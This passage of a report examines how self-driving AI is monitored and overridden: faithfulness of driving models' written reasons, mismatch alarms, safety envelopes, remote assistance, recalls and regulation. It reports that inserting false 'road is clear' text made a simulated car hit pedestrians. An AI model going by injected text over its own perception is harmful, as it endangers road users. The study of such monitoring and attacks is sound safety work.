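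Foutter and colleagues used 200 scenes to compare the driving model Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the two versions' written reasons differed in substance and whether they fitted the scene, and the researchers checked which version's path was closer to the recorded one. Reinforcement learning often improved the path even when the reasons stayed the same or got worse. The researchers describe the link between better reasons and better paths as inconclusive.

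They then trained a planner of their own to write a scene description, a justification and a named manoeuvre before producing a path. A second model, called Pinocchio, scored five links in this chain:

- from the image to the description
- from the description to the justification
- from the justification to the manoeuvre
- from the manoeuvre to the path
- from the justification directly to the path

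Pinocchio learned from labels written by Gemini, which had agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the link. The researchers used its scores as a reward during reinforcement learning on about 100,000 scenes, then tested the planner on about 20,000 scenes from Germany:

| Training | All links consistent | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 27.7% | 6.12 m |
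| Reward for accurate paths only | 43.4% | 4.17 m |
| Added reward for resembling expert reasons | 57.5% | 4.28 m |
| Added reward from Pinocchio | 61.4% | 4.32 m |

Rewarding the model only for accurate paths, and not for its text, raised consistency between the two by almost 16 percentage points. This is probably because better paths fit the scene more often, and so also fit a correct text more often. That could happen even if the text had no influence on the path.

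Pinocchio's reward improved consistency further, most clearly in the links to the path. But the researchers trained the planner with a reward that imitates Gemini's judgments, then used Gemini to judge the final results. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a perfectly consistent model may still compute its path without using the text. They don't report whether editing the text moved the planner's path more after training than before, which would be the natural next test. Their planner's text and path both reacted in five of the 66 scenes with added hazards (7.6%), compared with three for Alpamayo 1.5, which they describe as 1.6 times Alpamayo's rate.

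The Alpamayo models give some evidence that a model's written reasons can gain influence over its path without the path matching them any better. In Manalu and colleagues' tests, negating the written decision moved Alpamayo 1.5's path about six times as far as Alpamayo-R1's, but the two models' paths matched their stated directions about equally badly. Nguyen and colleagues also found effects three to five times weaker in Alpamayo-R1. Reinforcement learning may explain the difference, as they suggest, but they also say that Alpamayo 1.5 has a stronger language model and more training data.

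The rule used as a reward may be too crude. Yu and colleagues rebuilt NVIDIA's matching rule from its published description and tested it on their 100 reliable texts. It caught only 9 of the 26 mismatches that people found and wrongly flagged 13 of the 74 matching pairs. Their version may differ from the original, but if it is close, a model could earn the reward with many paths that a person would say contradict the text.

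### When is a mismatch a useful alarm?

Engineers can use a model's text to find faults even if the text doesn't reflect how the model made its decision. If the model writes that it will turn left but plans a path into the kerb, something has gone wrong. Yu and colleagues' data support this argument. Among the 100 pairs of text and path in which the text was reliable, 7 of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 matching ones.

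They built an automatic check that gives a language model the text, the path and the path's position relative to the lane. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, it caught 21 of the 26 mismatches between text and path and wrongly flagged 4 matching pairs. Without the lane information, it caught 18 and wrongly flagged 15. As a safety alarm, the version with lane information flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe paths, but also 18 of the 91 safe ones.

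How useful such an alarm is depends on how rare unsafe plans are. If a share b of all plans is unsafe, and the alarm flags a share r of the unsafe plans and a share f of the safe ones, then

share of alarms that are real = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

In this test 9% of paths were unsafe, so 7 of the 25 alarms, or 28%, were real. Suppose only one plan in 10,000 is unsafe on the road. With the same r and f, only about one alarm in 2,500 would be real, and at ten plans a second the car would produce about two false alarms every second. For half the alarms to be real, the alarm would have to flag no more than about one safe plan in 13,000. An alarm that brakes the car would need to be at least that good, because needless braking is a hazard too.

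An engineer looking through recordings can tolerate far more false alarms. Reviewing the 25 flagged pairs would find 7 of the 9 unsafe paths, while 25 pairs picked at random would contain about two. The alarm would stop helping the engineer only if it flagged safe plans nearly as often as unsafe ones, which it flags 78% of the time.

Speed is another obstacle to using the check in the car. One large judge took 3.75 seconds per pair, long enough for the car to make another 37 plans. The only judge that nearly kept up with the car's planning took 0.102 seconds, but it flagged 38 of the 91 safe paths. Requiring two mismatches in a row reduces false alarms. With a small judge, it raised the share of flagged pairs that were true mismatches from 58% to 88%, but lowered the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%.

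People had also removed the unreliable texts before this test, which nobody can do while a car is driving. Eight of the 17 unsafe paths in the full set of 150 came with those texts. A consistency check also can't catch an error that the text and the path share. If the network misses a red light, it may write "the road is clear" and plan to drive on, so the text and path match. In a separate set of 15 unsafe paths from hazardous scenes, 5 matched their texts. The lack of an alarm is therefore no evidence that the plan is safe, and the car still needs monitors that don't depend on the text.

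### Editing the text as an override

If the text a driving model writes affects the path it plans, a person or another program might correct the car by rewriting that text. In one encouraging test by Nguyen and colleagues, Alpamayo 1.5 did not finish a route on an empty suburban road in any of four trials. It kept getting stuck because it wrote about speed bumps and animals that weren't there. When the researchers replaced its text with an instruction to accelerate, it finished every time.

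The same method also caused crashes. The researchers placed an obstacle in the simulation and inserted text saying the road was clear. The car always stopped without this text, but with it the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in four of four trials and one in the middle of the lane in three of four. The text had no effect when the obstacle was a stopped car in the lane. Text can therefore override the images when the obstacle is hard to see, which is also when the model is most likely to write a wrong sentence.

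Text also has only a weak effect on braking. Falling 20.1 metres behind in 5.9 seconds corresponds to an average difference in acceleration of about 1.2 metres per second squared, while an emergency stop on a dry road can reach 7 or more. With ORION, the only handwritten text that made the car brake more than usual was the one meant to make it accelerate.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that the more the text influences the path, the better it explains the path, but the more harm its errors can do, including causing crashes. They suggest catching invented objects before the text reaches the path decoder, or limiting how far the text can change safety-critical decisions. For Alpamayo 1.5, a simple version would be to delete a suspect sentence instead of rewriting it, since deletion barely changed the model's paths on average. Nobody has tested whether this is safe in the scenes where the sentence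 is wrong.

An emergency override by text also has a practical problem. Someone or something has to detect the pedestrian before writing "stop for the pedestrian", and a component that detects the pedestrian can command the brakes directly. Rewriting the text makes more sense for a stuck car that has time to wait, provided that a separate check can still reject the new path.

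## Overriding the system on the road

At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 metres a second. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react travels about 21 metres before braking, and braking at 8 m/s² takes another 13.9² / (2 × 8), or about 12 metres. The car therefore stops about 33 metres and just over three seconds after the driver first sees the hazard. Nobody can find a faulty feature, change it and check the effect in that time, so feature edits should be made in the workshop. The overrides that work on the road act at later stages of the system, on the list of objects, the planned path or the whole car.

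| Where the override acts | Who or what triggers it | How fast it works | Does it require understanding the network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature | An engineer, who then has to retest the software | Days to weeks | Yes |
| A concept score | An engineer replaying a recording, or a rule set in advance | Minutes by hand, milliseconds by rule | Only what the score means |
| A perception output, such as an object | A second sensor or a plausibility check | A fraction of a second | No |
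| The planned path | A safety envelope or emergency braking | A fraction of a second | No |
| The whole car | A driver, a fault monitor or a remote assistant | About 1.5 seconds to several minutes | No |
| The whole fleet | The maker or a regulator | Hours for operating limits, weeks for new software | Not for limits, usually for a repair |

Fast overrides, such as a program capping a concept score in milliseconds, are possible because engineers worked out beforehand when they are safe.

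### Checking what perception reports

The cyclist in the dusk frame reflects laser light and radar waves, so a detector that uses only lidar may report the cyclist even if the camera network misses them. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), written at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, recommends at least two independent subsystems that can each detect any given object. Its target is at most one fatal failure in 10⁹ hours of driving, which would take roughly 30 billion miles to demonstrate on the road. With two independent subsystems, each can fail about once in 32,000 hours, because (3.2 × 10⁻⁵)² is about 10⁻⁹. Engineers can check that rate on recordings, and the paper estimates that about 100,000 hours would be enough.

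The maker also has to decide what the car does when the subsystems disagree. Suppose each one misses 1% of obstacles and reports a phantom obstacle in one frame out of 10,000, independently of the other. If the car brakes when either reports an obstacle, it misses only 0.01% of obstacles but brakes for phantoms about twice as often as it would with one subsystem. If it brakes only when both report one, phantom braking almost disappears, but the car misses about 2% of obstacles.

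Plausibility checks compare an output with what engineers know about the world, for example that a pedestrian can't be four metres tall or that a van can't jump ten metres sideways between frames. *Real-Time Explainable Plausibility Verification for DNN-based Automotive Perception* (Keser, 2023) reviews other versions, which use the network's own uncertainty or compare detections across sensors. Keser also points out that a checker that runs alongside the network and starts only when the network reports something can catch false detections but not missed objects. Such a checker would never have examined the missed red light. Keser proposes to fix this by building the check into the network itself, but that would make the checker less independent.

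Detectors of unfamiliar inputs don't need a reported object. One common kind records a layer's activations f on the training images, calculates their average μ and their covariance Σ (how much they vary, and how they vary together), and scores each new frame by its distance from the average:

d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Say a layer has two units that vary independently around zero, the first typically by 3 and the second by 0.5. The activation (3, 0) is ordinary, with d = 1. The activation (0, 3) has the same length, but d = 6, so the detector raises an alarm, even if nobody knows what either unit responds to.

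The alarm doesn't indicate what is wrong or what the car should do, and the threshold is hard to choose. At ten frames a second, a detector that wrongly flags one frame in 1,000 raises 36 false alarms an hour. It can also miss dangerous errors, because a network can misread a scene that resembles its training data, such as a wet street at dusk with a red light.

### A safe distance that the planner has to keep

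A safety envelope is a set of limits that every path has to meet, whichever network proposed it. The best-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues built from five common-sense rules, including "do not hit someone from behind" and "right-of-way is given, not taken". For a car following another in the same direction, the smallest safe gap is

d_min = max(0, v_r ρ + ½ a_accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_accel)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max))

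Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes at b_max while the rear car accelerates at a_accel until it responds and then brakes at only b_min.

For two cars at 50 km/h, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a_accel = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 m/s², the safe gap is 6.9 + 0.3 + 27.7 − 12.1, or about 23 metres. If the gap gets smaller than that, the rear car must start braking at b_min or harder within half a second and continue until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped.

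A short proof shows that this prevents rear-end collisions. Before any collision, the gap must at some moment stop being safe. At that moment it is still just long enough for the required response, so the rear car either regains a safe gap or stops in time, and the same argument applies the next time the gap gets too small. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the approach as making collision avoidance a mathematical theorem. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies such rules, treating cars driving in the same direction separately from cars driving towards each other.

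The rule also takes little computation, because the car works out a limit on its acceleration for each road user separately and applies the strictest one.

The theorem holds only if other drivers stay within the assumed values, and choosing those values is a compromise. If b_max is infinite, the car has to treat every vehicle ahead as if it stood still. The gap in the example grows to 35 metres, and other drivers would keep cutting into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values. They also show that the rule can't protect a car from everyone else, because a car boxed in on a busy highway can do nothing to guarantee that the cars around it won't hit it.

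Fixed rules can make up for a bad planner, as they did with the cyclist in the CW-Net road tests, but only if perception has detected the danger.

### Emergency braking and false alarms

Emergency braking has a simpler trigger, the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. A car heading for a stationary object at 50 km/h has to start braking at 8 m/s² before the time to collision falls below v / (2a) = 0.87 seconds. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react has to notice the object when the time to collision is still 2.4 seconds. An automatic system can use most of those 1.5 seconds, up to 15 frames at ten frames a second, to make sure the object is real.

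False alarms still happen, and the driver behind may not expect the car to brake. In February 2022 the US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation after 354 complaints about unexpected braking in Teslas that were using driver assistance. Complaints are a poor measure of how often this happens, since nobody knows how many drivers didn't report it. But they show why makers hesitate to let every monitor control the brakes. The check that compares a driving model's written reasons with its path raises far too many false alarms to be given that control.

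Braking in time may also be physically impossible. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) and braked before the collision. The child reported minor injuries. At that speed, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 3.6 metres to stop even with no delay, so no override can prevent a collision with someone who steps out closer than that.

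### Errors that the safety layer inherits

The safe-distance rule takes speeds and distances from perception. Suppose the van ahead is standing still, but perception reports that it is moving at 50 km/h, the same speed as the car. The rule then gives a safe distance of 23 metres instead of the correct 35. When the gap shrinks to 23 metres, the car takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 4 m/s², which is all the rule requires. It hits the van at about 29 km/h, though braking at 8 m/s² would have stopped it in time. If perception had missed the van altogether, the rule would not have applied to it, and the car would not have braked.

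The theorem still holds in both cases because it applies only to the objects in the list. A proof about the rule therefore does not show whether the car can detect the van.

Adding sensors helps only to the extent that their failures are independent. In the earlier calculation, two subsystems that each failed once in 32,000 hours reached the target of 10⁻⁹. If low sun or heavy spray makes the second subsystem fail too in 1% of the hours in which the first fails, the joint failure rate rises to 3.2 × 10⁻⁷, about 300 times the target. Even a weak connection between failures removes nearly all the benefit, and testing each subsystem separately would never reveal that connection.

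Independence therefore has to cover more than the sensors. Two networks can miss the same things if their makers trained them on the same recordings, or labelled one network's training data with the other's outputs. They can also fail together if they share a computer, a power supply or a clock. Waymo's sensor fusion encoder is a single learned component, so its outputs count as one channel, however many sensors feed it. A separate channel needs its own route from sensor to decision and must be able to brake the car whatever the planner outputs.

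An end-to-end model is harder to override because a safety envelope needs the positions and speeds of objects, which the model does not normally output. The maker can add an output that lists them, but it shares many layers with the steering, so both can fail in the same situations. A small separate detector would be less accurate on average but would probably be a better check. Engineers can test this by collecting the frames in which the main network fails and counting how often the separate detector fails on them too.

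### Handing control to a driver

A driver can override the whole system without understanding any of it, as long as they are watching. A reaction time of 1.5 seconds is realistic only for someone already looking at the road. In a Level 3 car the driver may be reading, and a takeover usually takes a few seconds. If it takes four, the car travels 56 metres at 50 km/h and 144 metres at 130 km/h before the driver is in control. The car has to drive safely over that whole distance, even if it requested the takeover because its perception stopped working.

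Level 2 cars need constant supervision, which people find hard to keep up when they rarely have to intervene. The safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had been looking at a phone. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because the controls meant to keep drivers attentive while using Autosteer might not be enough to prevent misuse. Four months later, after more crashes, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Driver takeover is therefore least dependable when a system performs well enough to seem safe but still needs supervision.

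### Stopping when nobody is at the wheel

A driverless car that can't continue needs somewhere safe to end up, which engineers call a minimal-risk condition. To get there, it may pull over, stop in the lane or drive slowly to a better place. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that seven US companies answered a Senate inquiry in 2026, and several said their cars often pull off the road if they can't reach a remote assistant in time. These manoeuvres rely on perception too. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian, stopped and then dragged her along the road as it pulled over.

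Even if stopping is safe for each car, many stopped cars can disrupt a city's traffic. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. Waymo had programmed them to treat such signals as four-way stops, but they sometimes asked a person for confirmation first. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo acknowledges that a spike in these requests created a backlog and that the delays added to congestion. Stanford CIS, an internet-law centre, observed that some stopped robotaxis blocked others. Clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

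Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. The distinction is fair, but the confirmation requests were a safety measure, and the delay they caused depended on how many cars made them at once. Suppose 70 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. If 500 cars send requests at the same moment, the last one waits about three and a half minutes at its junction. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they would request confirmation less often.

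### Advice from a remote assistant

Waymo's remote assistants answer questions that a car sends, and the car's software can reject their answers. They don't watch the cars continuously or steer them. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 for those abroad. In February 2026 about 70 were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Only a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

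Signals take at least half a second to carry a question to an assistant abroad and bring back the answer, and a car at 50 km/h covers 7 metres in that time. The assistant also needs time to understand the scene. Remote assistance is therefore for cars that have stopped or have time to spare. After the collision in Santa Monica, the assistant called the emergency services and directed the car to the kerb.

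Tesla allows more, and told Markey's office that its remote operators can drive a car at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). It gave no figures for the delay between car and operator. Other companies reported average one-way delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds. At 10 mph, a car travels 2.2 metres in half a second, which is enough to reach a pedestrian standing in front of it. All seven companies refused to say how often their remote staff intervene, so outsiders can't tell how much the cars' safety depends on those staff.

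All seven also said that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. A case in Austin on 12 January 2026 makes that hard to accept without evidence. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent an assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

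Markey's office asks whether a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence explains the mistake. Delay seems an unlikely cause, because the assistant was in Michigan and the car was standing still. It is more useful for an engineer to ask what the car should do when it detects what may be a school bus and the assistant says it isn't one. Driving on can kill a child, which is far worse than losing a minute to a needless wait. A maker could require a second assistant to confirm any answer that releases the car from a stop, or have the car wait for the flashing lights to go out whatever the assistant says.

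### Changing the whole fleet

A maker can also override its cars by restricting where they drive or by replacing their software. In the United States it has to file a recall if the fault is a safety defect, even when the cars never visit a garage. Waymo owns its robotaxis, so it can change all of them without waiting for owners. Its recalls in 2025 and 2026 show how long each kind of correction takes:

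| Fault | First event in the filing | Operating limits | Software on all affected cars | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | 22 September 2025 | None reported | 17 November 2025 | More violations, and an inquiry in November 2026 |
| Driving into flooded lanes | 20 April 2026 | The same day | Still in development when Waymo filed in May | |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 11 April 2026 | In April, and again on 19 May | 29 June 2026 | Eleven closed-lane incidents in October and November |

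The flood case is the clearest example of correcting a car's behavior without understanding its network. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, but drove on. The error was in the car's decision, not its perception. Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood.

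NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the school-bus fault to an August 2025 software release that changed how Waymo's cars predict what other road users will do. The cars had a feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. After the change, when a car had stopped for a bus, the software could determine that the car was blocking the bus and make the car drive on. Waymo took 56 days from the first known event to finish updating the fleet, and in that time its cars received 12 citations.

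The update may not have been enough. Most of the incidents that NHTSA is now examining happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Austin violation also happened after the update, but a person's wrong answer caused it. NHTSA has to separate such cases from failures of the update, which it can do only if Waymo kept records of what each car detected, the questions it sent and the answers it received.

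On freeways, Waymo's cars sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave more weight to avoiding other hazards. In May 2026, seven of them drove between the cones marking a closed lane in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the June update improved recognition, changed the priorities and made the cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone. Like any safety layer that relies on the same perception, slowing down doesn't help if the car fails to recognise the zone. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars out of construction zones planned in advance. This doesn't depend on recognising cones, but it can't cover a lane that police close without notice.

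In November, police set up a rolling roadblock on a freeway. A Waymo car tried to overtake them and briefly drove onto the shoulder, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Three other Waymo cars had driven into an active construction zone the day before. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that the company then suspended freeway driving nationwide. Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars. At the end of November it still had no software fix and was keeping every car off the freeway as the remedy.

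## What regulators and crash investigators can inspect

When the US regulator NHTSA investigates why Waymo cars passed stopped school buses, its findings depend on what the law lets it demand and what the company kept. An authority might test how a car behaves, read its design documents, collect data from the road, obtain the model or ask how it works inside. Current laws rely mostly on tests, documents and recordings. Some also provide a way to access the software, but none requires a maker to explain what its networks' features respond to.

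### What a European authority can demand

In the European Union, a national authority must approve a type of vehicle before its maker can sell it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the terms for fully automated vehicles that drive within a fixed area, run between two hubs or park themselves. The small-series scheme that made such approvals possible limits a maker to registering 1,500 vehicles of a type per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds technical rules for self-parking at up to 30 km/h, as the first step towards lifting that limit.

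The behavioural tests are specific. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. When a cyclist or vehicle cuts into its lane, it must avoid a collision if the time to collision at that moment is more than

v_rel / (2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v_rel is the closing speed, β is the car's braking (6 m/s² if everyone on board is belted in), ρ is the 0.1 seconds it takes to start braking and τ is the 0.3 seconds the brakes need to reach full force. If the cyclist in the dusk frame swings around the van at 15 km/h, in front of a car doing 50 km/h, the closing speed is 9.7 m/s and the limit is 0.81 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.06 seconds, a gap of about 10 metres. The rule applies in any light or weather, as long as the cyclist was visible for 0.72 seconds beforehand.

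The authority picks the speeds, targets and road layouts, which makes it harder to tune a car to the test. The authority also can't approve a car on simulations alone. However, a pass doesn't show which features of a dummy cyclist made the car stop.

The maker also has to hand over documents, including a list of every input and "how each variable affects the ADS behaviour" (ADS stands for automated driving system). This requirement comes closest to demanding an explanation, but a maker can't describe the effect of every pixel in a camera frame. It will probably write that the camera detects road users and signals, which is true but gives the authority no information about the network. The maker doesn't have to hand over its confidential hazard analysis, but must let the authority inspect it, for example at the company's offices, and preserve it for ten years after production ends.

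Authorities also test what happens when a unit fails, by feeding in the signals that a faulty one would produce. This resembles activation patching applied to whole units. In a modular system, a tester could delete a cyclist from the detector's output and see how the planner responds. An end-to-end model may count as a single unit, so the tester could falsify only its inputs or outputs.

An authority that wants access to the software itself can use the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), the general law on vehicle approval. Legislators tightened the rules after finding that some makers had programmed cars to perform differently during tests. According to legalblog.ie's *Surveillance Vehicles [EU]*, makers now have to open a car's software protocols to outside checks. The law covers software and algorithms that the authority considers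 necessary for its work, so an authority could argue for access to a network's weights. The authority would still need a working copy of the network, labelled images and people who can fit probes. The 2022 regulation requires assessors to be competent in two safety standards, but not in examining neural networks.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to keep logs and to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, but these rules don't apply directly to vehicles under type approval. The European Commission only has to take them into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

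### Approval that continues after the sale

In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) examines how the 2022 regulation deals with systems that nobody can fully inspect. He starts from the sociologist Jenna Burrell's three sources of opacity in algorithms: deliberate secrecy, outsiders' lack of technical skill, and the way machine learning works at scale. He adds a fourth source, behaviour that emerges only when a system operates in an open physical environment such as traffic.

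Eriksson identifies three changes in how regulators work. They limit where the car may drive, test the whole system's behaviour instead of its components' mechanisms, and move part of the testing onto public roads and into the period after sale. He concludes that approval never resolves the uncertainty, and that the public have become subjects in a laboratory that keeps expanding.

The regulation's text largely supports him. A maker that departs from the listed test parameters must justify its assumptions and support them with monitoring data from cars in service, which a new system doesn't have yet. After approval, the maker must report safety-critical events without delay, some other problems within a month, and its overall record every year. Its safety management certificate lasts at most three years.

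An engineer who finds a cracked brake line can usually work out which other cars are at risk. When a network misses a red light, nobody knows which other scenes would cause the same error. "Laboratory" may still sound harsh, since defects in brakes and airbags also often come to light after sale. But Eriksson's argument is strongest on this point, because regulators can count a learned component's failures after sale without being any better able to predict the next one.

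This approach also needs authorities that follow up on the reports. In *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving*, Avenoso (2026) argues that Europe has removed many limits on assisted driving without adapting its safety monitoring. He heads the European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for safer roads, and is writing about cars with a supervising driver. Driverless cars will make follow-up harder, because there may be no driver to interview.

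### The UN rules and the argument over end-to-end models

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations' forum for vehicle standards adopted a regulation on driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the rules the first of their kind worldwide. The regulation, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some lighter vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules. A parallel technical regulation is meant for countries such as the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles.

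The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation 185 on 30 July and gave them six months to object. The regulation had been adopted by early December 2026 but was not yet in force because that period hadn't ended. It won't bind countries that opt out.

The drafts required a car to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Japan's representative told the forum that they relied less on pass-or-fail tests than on the maker's safety management, its safety case and reports from the road, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the session. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell.

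An auditor can use a safety case to ask about a learned component. If a maker claims that its network detects cyclists at dusk, the auditor can ask for the evidence and challenge it. But the maker writes the claims, so it can rely entirely on test results and leave out how the network recognises cyclists.

In October 2026, governments proposed different ways to go further, according to the papers that GlobalAutoRegs summarises. Japan wants the working group to consider specific requirements for end-to-end models. It is concerned that people can't see how these models decide, that results are hard to reproduce, and that investigators will struggle to find the root cause of a crash. The Netherlands proposes auditing how companies manage their data, training, testing and updates. Its plan would avoid AI-specific technical tests and new approvals for updated models.

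The Dutch plan suits software that changes every few weeks, and a good audit might catch a maker that retrains without proper tests. But such an audit wouldn't help an investigator find out why one car missed one light. Japan has identified that problem but not yet proposed a rule. A modest rule would require a maker to be able to rerun its model on stored data and get the same output. The Commission's 2022 regulation already requires this of simulators with random elements, but its section on recorded data doesn't require it of the driving model.

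### Britain, the United States and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company must take responsibility for how an authorised car drives, and it commits an offence if it withholds or falsifies important safety information. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to prevent future ones, not to assign blame. Much of the detail depends on secondary rules, and the government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

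In the United States, no federal authority tests an automated car's driving before it goes on sale. NHTSA's 2021 standing order, which it relaxed in 2025, requires companies to report certain crashes. When NHTSA suspects a safety defect, it can demand records, order written answers and force a recall. It could ask a company for camera images, the network or the results of an experiment on the network, but it generally uses these broad powers only after something has gone wrong. NHTSA is also collecting comments until July 2027 on new guidance that may cover safety cases and data recording, but GlobalAutoRegs notes that the guidance is voluntary.

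China opened a pilot programme for Level 3 and Level 4 cars in 2023. Makers must pass tests and submit safety documents before their cars can use public roads under the programme. A mandatory standard, GB 44497-2024, has required data recorders in new types of automated vehicle since January 2026. Makers must also file software updates with the authorities, which helps investigators establish what software a car was running.

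| Rules | Behavioural tests | Documents | Recorded data | Access to the model | Explanation of its internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU type approval | Yes, on track and road | Yes, some on site only | 17 kinds of event | On request, if needed for approval | Only a general account of inputs and design |
| UN Regulation 185 | Yes, in support of the safety case | Safety case and management audit | Yes | No specific duty | None; Japan wants to discuss end-to-end models |
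| Britain's 2024 Act | Set by later rules | Yes | Set by later rules | Through investigation powers | None |
| US federal law | None for automated driving skill | On demand | Crash reports, more on demand | Through defect investigations | Written answers on demand, no set method |
| China | Yes, in the pilot programme | Yes | Yes, by mandatory standard | No specific duty | None |

### What the technical standards ask

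Technical standards give engineers more detailed advice about learned components. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken wire or a software bug, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a working network missing a red light in wet weather. Engineers who follow ISO 21448 search for the conditions that trigger such errors, reduce the risk and estimate how much remains.

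ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies both ideas to AI. A maker has to set safety requirements for the learned component, show that the data fit them, assess the remaining errors and keep checking after release. Under UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles without a human driver, a maker has to produce a safety case that addresses a list of hazards and weaknesses, including gaps in the training data and the effects of retraining. The standard also requires independent assessment. Makers may use heat maps, probes or dictionary features as evidence under either standard, but don't have to.

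A company must follow a standard only if a law or contract requires it. The European Commission's 2022 regulation requires assessors to know ISO 26262 and an earlier version of ISO 21448, but this requirement does not oblige every car to meet them. A carmaker can require the supplier of its perception network to follow ISO/PAS 8800 by writing that standard into their contract.

### Tempe, 2018

Omeiza (2022), in *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, recounts a thought experiment from the International Telecommunication Union. An empty self-driving car hits a girl named Molly as she crosses the road alone, and nobody sees it happen. Omeiza argues that a faithful account of what the car observed and which road rules and signs it acted on would help investigators. Two real crashes show how much of this information ordinary logs contain.

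On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB published its report the following year. Using the car's logs, investigators could establish how the software had classified her and where it expected her to go:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
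| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors had detected the pedestrian in plenty of time. But whenever the software reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it didn't recognise that she was steadily crossing the road. Its designers also hadn't accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

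The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay to avoid reacting to false alarms. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h). The logged speeds imply that it was about 22 metres away when the delay began. Immediate braking at 7 m/s², the system's limit, would have cut the impact speed to roughly 30 km/h.

The investigators didn't need activations for any of this. They got the sequence from intermediate outputs and traced the discarded history and the delay to two choices in the software's design. Activations might have helped to show why the lidar classification kept changing, for example whether the bicycle's frame or the bags on it caused the changes. An engineer would want to know that to improve the network, but the two design choices would have remained dangerous even with a somewhat better classifier.

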